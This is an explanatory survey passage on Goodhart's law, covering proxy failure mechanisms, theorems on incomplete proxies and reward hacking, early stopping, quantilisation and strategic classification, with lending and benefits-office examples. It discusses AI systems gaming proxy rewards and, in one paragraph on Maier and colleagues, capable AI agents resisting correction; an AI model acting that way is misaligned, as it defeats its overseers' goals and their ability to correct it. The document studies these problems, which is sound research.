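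Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two settings. In the first, the target and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and a covariance c that measures how they move together. For a high cut-off m, the average target among those accepted is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, this fraction is the same as in the employer's formula. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8 when c = 0, 0.71 when c = 0.25, and 1 when c = −0.25. A negative covariance raises the fraction because the most skilled people tend to score below their true skill, so those who still score highly are very good. In each case, the correlation between proxy and target among top scorers goes to zero, but the target keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". They assume that the target varies more than the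 error, which rules out proxies that were negatively correlated with the target from the start.

In their second setting, the target is exponential and the error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors tend to occur where the target is small. Selection now drives the target to zero, its lowest possible value. They call this "strong", using the word more strictly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang do. The target falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because in this model a thinner tail ties large errors more closely to small targets. How the error depends on the target can therefore matter more than how heavy the error's tail is.

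Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that dependence between the target and the error does not change the nature of the effect when the two are jointly normal. They conclude that the same holds when both have light tails, but this is false in general. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target is normal and the error averages zero at every value of the target. The error is normal for people whose target is near the middle and zero for everyone else. Extreme scorers then come almost entirely from the middle, and their average target returns to zero, the population average.

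Evidence on how often real scores fail this way is limited so far. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, and found that failures among the highest scores were rare and occurred only when the task was writing code. That is reassuring for moderate selection, but each question had only 32 candidate answers, so we can't tell from the data what happens at the top one in 1,000.

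### Extremal: the old pattern stops applying

In the *extremal* mechanism, cases with extreme scores differ from the ordinary cases in which the relationship between proxy and target was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the model is too simple, but its errors matter only outside the range of the data. In the second, a different process takes over at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds it was not built for.

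The lender that scores phone use can misjudge applicants who aren't trying to deceive it. Suppose a customer's true creditworthiness is x − x²/100, where x is the number of calls per day. If past borrowers made between 0 and 20 calls, this curve is almost straight, and the lender fits a line worth 0.85 points per call. An applicant who makes 100 calls a day gets 85 points, the highest score in the pool, but the true value is zero. In another pool, the highest score might go to a phone that makes 300 calls a day. That phone may belong to a shop that sells calls to passers-by, in which case the record doesn't describe one person's habits.

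El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a similar mistake in a system that recommends content. Their proxy underestimates how much users' tastes shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

Extremal failures can look like the effects of heavy-tailed noise, but they need a different fix. If a typing error produced an applicant's score, a second test would reveal it. Recounting the calls would not help the lender, because its applicant really does make 100 a day. The lender needs to find out whether people who call that often repay their loans, or avoid using its formula for them.

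### Causal: the decision-maker changes the system

The *causal* mechanism arises when a decision-maker changes the system instead of just choosing from it, and the change alters how the proxy and target are related. In the phone-lending example, steady work may explain both frequent calling and repayment, so a lender that approves people who already call often will tend to do well. But if the lender gives all its customers free minutes in the hope of improving repayment, they will call more without repaying any more reliably.

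Manheim and Garrabrant call this *metric manipulation*, though it involves no dishonesty here. They also describe intervening on a step between the target and the metric. For example, if people who can afford to repay keep more credit on their phones and therefore call more, the lender could top up everyone's credit, with the same disappointing result.

The lender could instead help all its customers find steady work, the shared cause of calls and repayment. Repayment would improve, but the number of calls would predict it less well because customers would differ less in how steady their work was. The lender might be unable to prevent this even if it foresaw it. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about windmills, which alter the wind speeds that their builders relied on when choosing a site.

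Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a software model can also end up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal if it learns from data without accounting for the data's causal structure.

### Adversarial: other people have their own goals

In the *adversarial* mechanism, someone whose goals differ from the decision-maker's causes the relationship to collapse. This can happen even if nobody changes any data. Suppose a broker brings applicants to a lender and earns a larger commission on some than on others. The broker has noticed that the lender's score overrates certain people, such as those who recently opened a savings account. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the lender's metric is

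lender's score = creditworthiness + X

where X is the amount by which the score overrates an applicant. The broker then favours applicants with a high value of

broker's metric = commission × X

If X averages zero, the broker's metric is unrelated to commission across all applicants. But the lender approves high scorers, who tend to have a high X, and among them the metric tracks commission. The lender's own cut-off therefore helps select the loans that pay the broker most.

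In other cases the decision-maker's rule creates the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call these *cobra effects*, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The applicant who spends an evening phoning friends to raise a credit score is a milder example. In formal models of such behaviour, people weigh the effort or expense of changing a signal against the value of the decision.

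Adversaries work through the other three mechanisms. An applicant who inflates a call count manipulates the metric, and a broker who searches for customers the score overrates increases the regressional error. The damage is harder to predict from past data because adversaries look for errors that ordinary applicants produce only by chance.

### What a single decision can set off

Regressional and extremal failures can both occur even when a lender applies a cut-off only once, to applicants who don't know the cut-off exists. How severe the failures are depends on how strict the cut-off is. An agency that accepts 60% of applicants selects mostly people with ordinary scores, whereas an employer that hires one person in 10,000 selects only people with extreme scores.

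Repeated optimisation puts more pressure on the proxy, because each round can start from the best cases of the last and move further from the original data. The risk also depends on the optimisation method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares training a language model under a KL penalty with choosing the best of n outputs. For a broad class of reward tails that excludes power laws, choosing the best of n avoids the most severe failure, because the reward can grow only slowly as n increases.

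A causal failure requires only one intervention. Adversarial failures can occur without repeated decisions, as long as people can respond to the rule. If a lender publishes its rule before anyone applies, the first round of applicants can already game it. Repeated rounds give people who were not told the rule a chance to work it out from who gets approved.

A lender's old records may reveal ordinary noise in a score and, if there are enough of them, whether the score predicts poorly among the highest scorers. But as the Lucas critique implies, they can't show how people will behave under a new policy, such as free minutes or a published cut-off.

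## When maximising an incomplete proxy makes things worse

Selecting on a noisy score is no worse than choosing at random if the noise is unrelated to the target. But maximising a proxy can do much more damage when the proxy competes for resources with other things that matter.

Suppose a benefits office has a fixed number of staff hours, and its managers measure how many claims it decides each week but not whether the decisions are correct. At first the office can speed up by cancelling pointless meetings. Once it has no slack left, it can decide more claims only by spending less time on each one, and the decisions get worse.

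### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off mathematically. The paper examines what happens when people give an AI system a goal that leaves out some of what they care about, but the model also fits the benefits office.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as the speed and accuracy of decisions. True value, U, and a cost function, C, both rise with every feature. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so once C(s) reaches 0, one feature can increase only if another decreases. Each feature has a lower bound. The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one. An optimiser moves the world between possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

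If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lower bound. As long as accuracy is above its lower bound, the office can cut accuracy slightly and use the staff time this frees to decide more claims, so speed has not yet reached its maximum. The same argument applies to any omitted feature, however much people care about it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation platform that has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. In the simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The best possible platform would score 5 on every feature, for a total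 of 20. If no feature can go below zero, maximising the sum of the two measured features gives about 7.1 for each and zero for the others, for a total of 14.1.

The theorem assumes that every feature uses the same limited resources. In a real benefits office, accuracy may save some of the staff time it requires, because wrong decisions lead to appeals that staff must handle. The office would then have a reason to maintain some accuracy even if nobody measured it. But this reason wouldn't extend to wrongful refusals that claimants don't challenge, since those take up no more staff time.

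### From minimised features to a worse outcome

The philosopher Sven Neth uses this theorem to build an argument against maximising proxies. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, sets it out as follows:

1. Maximising a proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum.
2. It is bad if all the omitted features are at their minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising a proxy is bad.

The theorem supports the first premise, but the second is not always true. In one of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The optimiser reduces x to zero to maximise y. Each unit of x it gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so every trade increases the true value.

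Another of Neth's examples shows how maximising a proxy can do harm. The two features are happiness and beauty, but the numbers work equally well if x is the benefits office's speed and y is its accuracy. Neither can go below zero. True value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many hours as the one before. The best possible state has both features at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. The table shows what happens if the office starts at (3, 3), uses up its spare hours and then trades accuracy for speed.

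| Stage | Speed (x) | Accuracy (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare hours used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of accuracy lost | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units lost | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| All accuracy lost | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The office gives up its last unit of accuracy for only 0.08 units of speed. Neth calls this kind of outcome *proxy failure*, a term from a paper by Braganza and co-authors.

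If the office starts at (2, 2) instead, it ends at the same point, but maximising the proxy raises its value from 4 to 4.25. It would do better to stop earlier, since it could reach a value of 6 by using its spare hours and leaving accuracy alone.

Neth considers three conditions that might support the second premise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed the first, *Compactness*. It requires that for every level of value u, the set of states with

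U(s) ≥ u and C(s) ≤ 0

is compact, which here means that the set includes its boundary and does not go on forever in any direction. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under Compactness, maximising an incomplete proxy can bring true value below any level u, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy. From that state, the optimiser can still lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. The state that maximises the proxy overall must therefore be worth less than u.

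Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the proof needs a feature that can fall far enough, and real features may not be able to. The benefits office satisfies Compactness, yet when it starts at (2, 2) it ends up better off, because accuracy can't go below zero.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any lower limit on true value. Suppose we measure the office's true value as 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This ranks the states as before, and the office still sacrifices its accuracy. But every state is now worth at least 0, so for u = 0 the set contains every state that the cost function allows. The compactness condition doesn't include the features' lower bounds, so this set is unbounded and the condition fails.

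Neth's own proposal starts with *Minimal Balance*, which holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Since maximising the proxy minimises all the omitted features, it can't lead to such a state. This condition is much easier to accept, and it doesn't require assigning numbers to value. But it only implies that maximising the proxy falls short of the ideal. The office that starts at (2, 2) also satisfies Minimal Balance.

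*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then make things worse than they are now. The office meets this condition at (3, 3), because its value without accuracy is at most 4.25, but not at (2, 2).

Actual Balance completes the argument, but it assumes much of the conclusion. The theorem establishes that the feature will reach its minimum, and the condition adds that any such state is worse than today's. The condition is useful because a decision-maker can check whether it is plausible. The managers can ask whether they would accept an office that decides claims as fast as possible with no regard for accuracy. They probably would not if the current service works reasonably well, but the answer is less obvious if claimants now wait two years for a decision.

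Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible value minus the value that the proxy leads to, which is 2.39 in this example. Measuring and pursuing the true target is worthwhile if it costs less than that. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the value that the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 for the office that starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a slight gain, for the one that starts at (2, 2).

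### Proxies that include every feature

Adding the missing features may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every feature people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that for any state in which no feature can improve without another getting worse, some proxy of this type would lead an optimiser there. In one of their examples, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

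This proves that harmful proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show such proxies are likely. In the benefits office, the weights have to be badly wrong for the proxy to be harmful. If managers value one unit of speed as much as two units of accuracy, the office reaches a true value of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. It gives up accuracy completely only if they weight speed at least 19 times as heavily as accuracy.

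Checking that a proxy is accurate in most cases does not rule out disaster either. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction. Its ratings match its designers' for three of the four possible settings, but it gives the highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. An optimiser chooses the highest-rated setting, so this one error determines the result.

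### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what a proxy would need for it to be safe to pursue without limit. They compare policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

Here each term is the policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

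Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because overlooking one room is then never enough to reverse a ranking.

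But this second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, gives a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5 each. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time gives a lower proxy reward of 0.4 but a higher true reward of 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, some small change in behaviour usually raises one and lowers the other, and a system that can adjust all its action probabilities can make that change. Considering only policies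 that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the system can still make small changes among them.

With a finite list of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A lender might therefore be safer if its system had to choose one of ten approved repayment plans than if it could set any combination of fees and dates. But the lender can't learn from the proof which proxy to use, and the advantage may disappear if the system can randomise among the plans.

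Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the loss is tiny or no training process would ever find the harmful policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a less demanding definition. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy is correlated with the true reward under some existing policy, but maximising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than that policy does. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the outcome with what people already have.

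### Replacing the proxy or stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could keep changing the proxy. Their method relies on each feature's *sensitivity*, which is the amount of true value that a little more spending on it would buy:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

When the benefits office reaches a speed of 4 and an accuracy of 2, extra spending on accuracy adds four times as much value as extra spending on speed, so the managers should start rewarding accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the features to which true value is most sensitive improves true value near the current state. Repeatedly updating the proxy this way is safe if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the system can waste resources, only switching it off immediately gives a worst-case guarantee.

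They also show that a system will reach the best possible state if it trades only between the most and least sensitive features, holds everything else constant, and receives regular updates.

Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements these methods require. To find the sensitivities, the managers would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value. Holding the other features constant is also difficult if nobody can observe them. This objection is strong against the guarantee but weaker against the general approach. An office that can't check every decision could recheck 200 a month and change its targets if errors rise, though it would still miss any problem that nobody had thought to look for.

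Feedback can also correct a proxy without replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition of hacking from *Correlated Proxies* to prove that, under its assumptions, maximising the corrected reward does at least as well as the policy people started with.

Using several proxies has similar benefits and limits. The managers could track both speed and the share of decisions overturned on appeal, so careless refusals would worsen their results. But people too ill or discouraged to appeal would not appear in either figure. Neth notes that a set of proxies can still omit what nobody can measure.

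A more modest strategy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to pursue a proxy until true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have another cause. If wrongful refusals rise, the new target may be responsible, or the office may be receiving more complicated claims. Institutions may also carry on despite clear warnings, as the Australian government did when tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's method.

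Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule for stopping training that doesn't require observing the true reward. They treat the proxy and the true reward as directions and assume that the angle between them is at most θ. At an angle of zero, the two rank every policy identically. The rule stops training once the proxy's gain for each unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. Beyond that point, at least one true reward consistent with the assumption would start to fall.

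The same geometry applies to the benefits office. The angle between its proxy, x, and its true value, x + y, is 45 degrees, so it should stop when the rate falls below 71% of the maximum. The rate drops to 55% as soon as the office runs out of spare hours, so it would stop there, at a true value of 6.58, the highest on its path. But if its managers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 5 degrees, it would continue until the true value had fallen to 4.89, below where it started.

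Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated environments. Without it, true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments as optimisation pressure on the proxy increased. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. That loss may be acceptable when a failure would do lasting harm, but it is hard to justify when mistakes do little harm.

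### Limiting optimisation in advance

*Quantilisation* limits how far a system can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those people would normally take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

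A 0.1-quantiliser picks at random from the top 10% of ordinary actions, so it makes any action at most ten times as likely as it ordinarily is. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary plans for running the benefits office scores highest on speed but would wrongly cut off thousands of people. A maximiser would always choose that plan, whereas a 0.1-quantiliser would choose it 1% of the time. In general, if ordinary actions cause an average hidden harm of k, a quantiliser that picks from the top fraction q causes an average hidden harm of at most k/q.

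*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when this guarantee holds. The guarantee requires a limit on how much good the unmeasured effects can do. Otherwise, a few actions with very large unmeasured benefits could make the average look acceptable even if most of the others were harmful, and the quantiliser might pick only from the harmful ones.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Quantilisers did better on all three tasks than systems that maximised the proxy. But only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping task did substantially better than systems that imitated human demonstrations. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These results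 are stronger evidence for avoiding full maximisation than for using quantilisers in particular.

Quantilisation also depends heavily on the base distribution. If caseworkers have often treated some group unfairly, a quantiliser that starts from their past behaviour may do the same. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The limits multiply over repeated decisions, so over five separate choices a 0.1-quantiliser could make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

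*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Training never satisfies its stated objective perfectly, and the objective never fully captures what the developers want. Maier and colleagues cite the work on heavy-tailed errors to argue that strong optimisation could turn these gaps into serious harm. Nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal and compare it with the proxy. They also expect capable AI agents to resist correction, which could make it impossible to recover from optimising too far. They therefore recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

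This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell developers where to set the limit. If they can't locate the breaking point, they can't be sure that any limit is below it. The mathematical results also cover only certain distributions of errors, so in other cases the danger might begin very late or not at all. A limit can still reduce the risk, and the case for one is strongest when people could not undo the damage.

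### What the theorems leave out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. The benefits office might lose its accuracy in a month or over 30 years, and a manager who plans to replace the proxy next year needs to know which. Neth points out that working out the timing would require further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

The basic model also has no uncertainty. Neth suggests replacing each feature with its expected value, and the results still hold. But this ignores how features vary together. An office that is slow in some weeks and inaccurate in others has a different problem from one that is slow and inaccurate in the same weeks, even if the averages are identical.

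Finally, the model has only one optimiser, and nobody reacts to it. In practice, claimants learn which answers lead to a quick approval, and staff learn which cases to avoid. Their responses can make the proxy fail sooner than the model implies, or for reasons unrelated to limited resources.

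## People who change their data to get a better decision

When a lender or a benefits office changes its rule, it also changes what people gain by altering their records. Computer scientists call the problem of choosing a rule when people can respond this way *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children tend to do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this fact to choose its pupils, parents could improve their children's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

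The paper describes a game with two moves. In a slightly simplified version, the decision-maker goes first and publishes a rule, f, which equals 1 for features it accepts and 0 for features it rejects. Each person then sees the rule and can change their features from x to x′, at a *manipulation cost* of c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth 1, they choose the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

People whom the rule already accepts do nothing. The others make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, if its cost is at most 1. The decision-maker wants to accept the people whose original features qualify them. Because it moves first, it can predict how everyone will respond and choose its rule accordingly. The model leaves out changes that also improve the target, so it treats every change as gaming.

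### Moving the threshold

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score. An applicant is qualified if her true score is at least 50. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and adding a point to her score costs 0.1, so she will add up to 10 points to get one.

If the lender sets its threshold at 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets a loan, and one in six of those loans goes to someone unqualified. If it raises the threshold to 60, only applicants with a true score of 50 or more find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the lender approves all the qualified applicants and no one else.

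| Threshold | True scores accepted | Mistakes per 100 applicants | Average cost of acceptance for a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 and above | 10 unqualified accepted | 0 |
| 55 | 45 and above | 5 unqualified accepted | 0.025 |
| 60 | 50 and above | None | 0.1 |
| 65 | 55 and above | 5 qualified rejected | 0.225 |

The higher threshold does not reduce gaming. At either threshold, applicants in the 10 points below it pay an average of 0.5 each to inflate their scores. These applicants are all unqualified when the threshold is 50 and all qualified when it is 60, so the lender has corrected its selection by shifting the expense to people who deserved a loan anyway. At the higher threshold, a qualified applicant with a true score of 55 who refuses to inflate it is denied a loan.

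### What the theory guarantees

The lender in this example can find the right threshold with simple arithmetic, but most real rules combine many features. Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can still get as close as it likes to the best achievable accuracy if the manipulation cost is *separable*, meaning that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x))

The cost of books fits this form, because a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 more books regardless of its other characteristics.

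When the cost of changing features is separable, everyone who changes theirs can aim for the same acceptable combination, the one that is easiest to reach. The rule affects who gets in only through how hard that combination is to reach, so the decision-maker needs to find only one number. The algorithm tries different cut-offs on past cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors. It is fast even when no fast algorithm could learn the true pattern, because manipulation blurs the details that make the pattern hard to learn.

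The best achievable accuracy may still be low. The proof implies that, under a separable cost, a rule can sort people only by c₁, which is roughly the cost of acquiring their original features. This works well if good borrowers' records would cost more to acquire than bad borrowers' records. If a good borrower's record and a bad borrower's would cost the same, no rule based on those features can distinguish the two.

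The guarantee also fails for costs in general. Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, even if the decision-maker knows who is qualified and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. This means that no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on every large problem unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no algorithm can always quickly find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same.

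These results describe the worst case, so a particular lender's problem may be much easier. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the estimated costs of gaming were significantly wrong.

### When points cost some people less

Raising the threshold to 60 worked because every applicant could raise their score by the same 10 points. Now suppose that the burden of adding a point is still 0.1 for half the applicants, but 0.2 for the others, who have less spare money or know less about credit scores. The second group will add at most five points, so the right threshold is 60 for the first group and 55 for the second.

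The lender has to choose one threshold for everyone. If it chooses 57, it accepts people in the first group with true scores of 47 or more, and people in the second group with true scores of 52 or more. People in the first group can raise their scores more easily, so an unqualified applicant there with a true score of 48 gets a loan, while a qualified applicant in the second group with a true score of 51 doesn't. Any other threshold between 55 and 60 produces the same total number of mistakes, divided differently between the groups.

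In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove that this pattern is general, both for a single score and for several features with linear costs. They assume that every change costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the advantaged group, and that anyone who would be qualified as a member of the advantaged group would also be qualified as a member of the disadvantaged group. Under these assumptions, a decision-maker that makes no avoidable errors can only make mistakes by accepting unqualified people from the advantaged group or rejecting qualified people from the disadvantaged group.

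The lender can't achieve near-perfect accuracy here, even if each group's cost is separable, because it can't tell from an applicant's score which group the applicant belongs to. It could avoid the problem by using a separate rule for each group, but Hu and colleagues note that decision-makers can rarely do this, especially when the group is legally protected.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, let gaming ability vary from person to person instead of between two groups. In their model, the decision-maker gives each person an amount, such as a credit limit, that rises with their score. The score is

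x = η + mβγ

where η is what the score would be if nobody had a reason to game it, γ is the person's gaming ability, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how much the decision depends on it. A high score may come from a high η or a high γ, and the decision-maker sees only the total.

The formula also shows why higher stakes make a score less useful. When more depends on the score, people's gaming abilities create larger differences between their scores, but η stays the same. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik prove that stronger incentives make people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would do naturally. They also find that showing those actions to more observers can make them less informative to the original observers. If landlords and employers start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to inflate them,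 and lenders may learn less.

Manipulated data can still be informative when some people can manipulate it more easily than others. Frankel and Kartik point out that, in the standard economic model of signalling, manipulation is easier for the people the decision-maker wants to favour. Everyone inflates their signal, but the better candidates inflate theirs more, so the decision-maker can still work out exactly how good each one is. The decision-maker loses information when the ability to manipulate depends on something else, such as money or inside knowledge.

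### Who pays for a stricter rule

The last column of the threshold table shows the *social burden*, as defined in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). This is the lowest cost at which each qualified person could get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The average includes people who would decide that acceptance isn't worth the cost.

Milli and colleagues assume that people must spend money or effort to reach features that indicate a better chance of success, but can move to worse ones without spending either. They prove that any gain in accuracy over the threshold that ignores gaming increases the social burden. They recommend considering the thresholds between that one and the most accurate one, instead of automatically choosing the most accurate. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid organisation can't expect people to spend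 much to prove their need, but false claims would use up scarce supplies.

The burden is heavier for people whose cost per point is higher. In the lending example, a threshold of 55 imposes an average cost of 0.025 on qualified applicants in the first group and 0.05 on those in the second. Raising the threshold to 60 increases these costs to 0.1 and 0.2, which quadruples the gap between the groups even though their true scores follow the same distribution. Milli and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold never narrows this gap when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's.

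The gap can also widen when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, if qualified people in one group have lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid. When they raised the threshold in their calculations, the burden of reaching it grew faster for Black borrowers. The scores are real data, but the researchers assumed that each point takes a fixed amount of effort to gain and tried several amounts, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

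Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing manipulation by the disadvantaged group can backfire. Suppose the lender considers rejecting a good borrower slightly worse than accepting a bad one, so it chooses a threshold of 55. A subsidy then lowers the second group's cost of manipulation from 0.2 to 0.1 per point. Everyone now pays the same, so the lender raises its threshold to 60 and makes no mistakes.

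The same people in the second group get loans as before, but none of them pays less. Someone with a true score of 55, who used to pay nothing, now pays 0.5. In the first group, some people lose their loans and others pay more to get them, so only the lender gains. Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies can have this effect, but not that they usually do. The effect depends on the lender responding with a stricter rule.

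### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

A lender that did not foresee any of this will still notice that its model has become less accurate. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when a decision-maker keeps doing so. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. Write D(θ) for the data that people produce in response to a rule θ, and L(θ, D) for the rule's average error on data D. A rule θ is a *stable point* if, for every other rule θ′,

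L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ))

This means that retraining on the data the rule produces gives back the same rule. A rule is an *optimal point* if, for every θ′,

L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′))

Here, no other rule would do better once people had responded to it.

Retraining can stop at a stable point that is far from optimal. Suppose every applicant again pays 0.1 per point, and the lender eventually learns who was qualified, even among those it rejected. With a threshold of 50, almost everyone who reports a score of exactly 50 is unqualified. The best correction on this data is to raise the threshold very slightly, which would reject everyone who reports 50. But applicants then aim for the new threshold, so the lender has to raise it again.

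This continues until the threshold reaches 55. Half the applicants who report exactly 55 are then qualified, so rejecting them would cause as many errors as it prevented. The lender stops there and keeps giving 5 loans per 100 applicants to unqualified people, although a threshold of 60 would eliminate the errors. The lender has data only on how people behave at the current threshold.

Frankel and Kartik's model has the same gap between the stable choice and the optimal one. Suppose η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m = 1. To estimate η, the decision-maker corrects for average inflation and multiplies the score by β.

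| How the decision-maker chooses β | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| It fits the rule to data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| It retrains until it reaches the stable point | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| It predicts how people will respond (optimal point) | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The rule that ignores gaming does no better than one that ignores the score. Retraining removes most of the error, but a β smaller than the one retraining settles on removes slightly more. At the stable point, β already fits the current data, so lowering it a little adds almost no error directly. The lower β also gives everyone less reason to game, which makes the scores more informative.

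A lender that chooses a β of 0.59 must keep it there even though its own data would support 0.74. Frankel and Kartik add that competition can make this impossible. If many banks use the same credit scores, a bank that deliberately underuses them loses out to its rivals, so the market may settle at the stable point even if every bank knows that a better one exists.

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. In this example, each round changes β according to

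new β = 1 / (1 + m²β²)

With m = 1, the sequence starts 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and settles at 0.68. With m = 3, it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. A high β leads to so much gaming that the next model gives the score little weight. People then stop gaming, and the model after that weights the score heavily again. A stable point still exists, at about 0.40, but retraining never reaches it.

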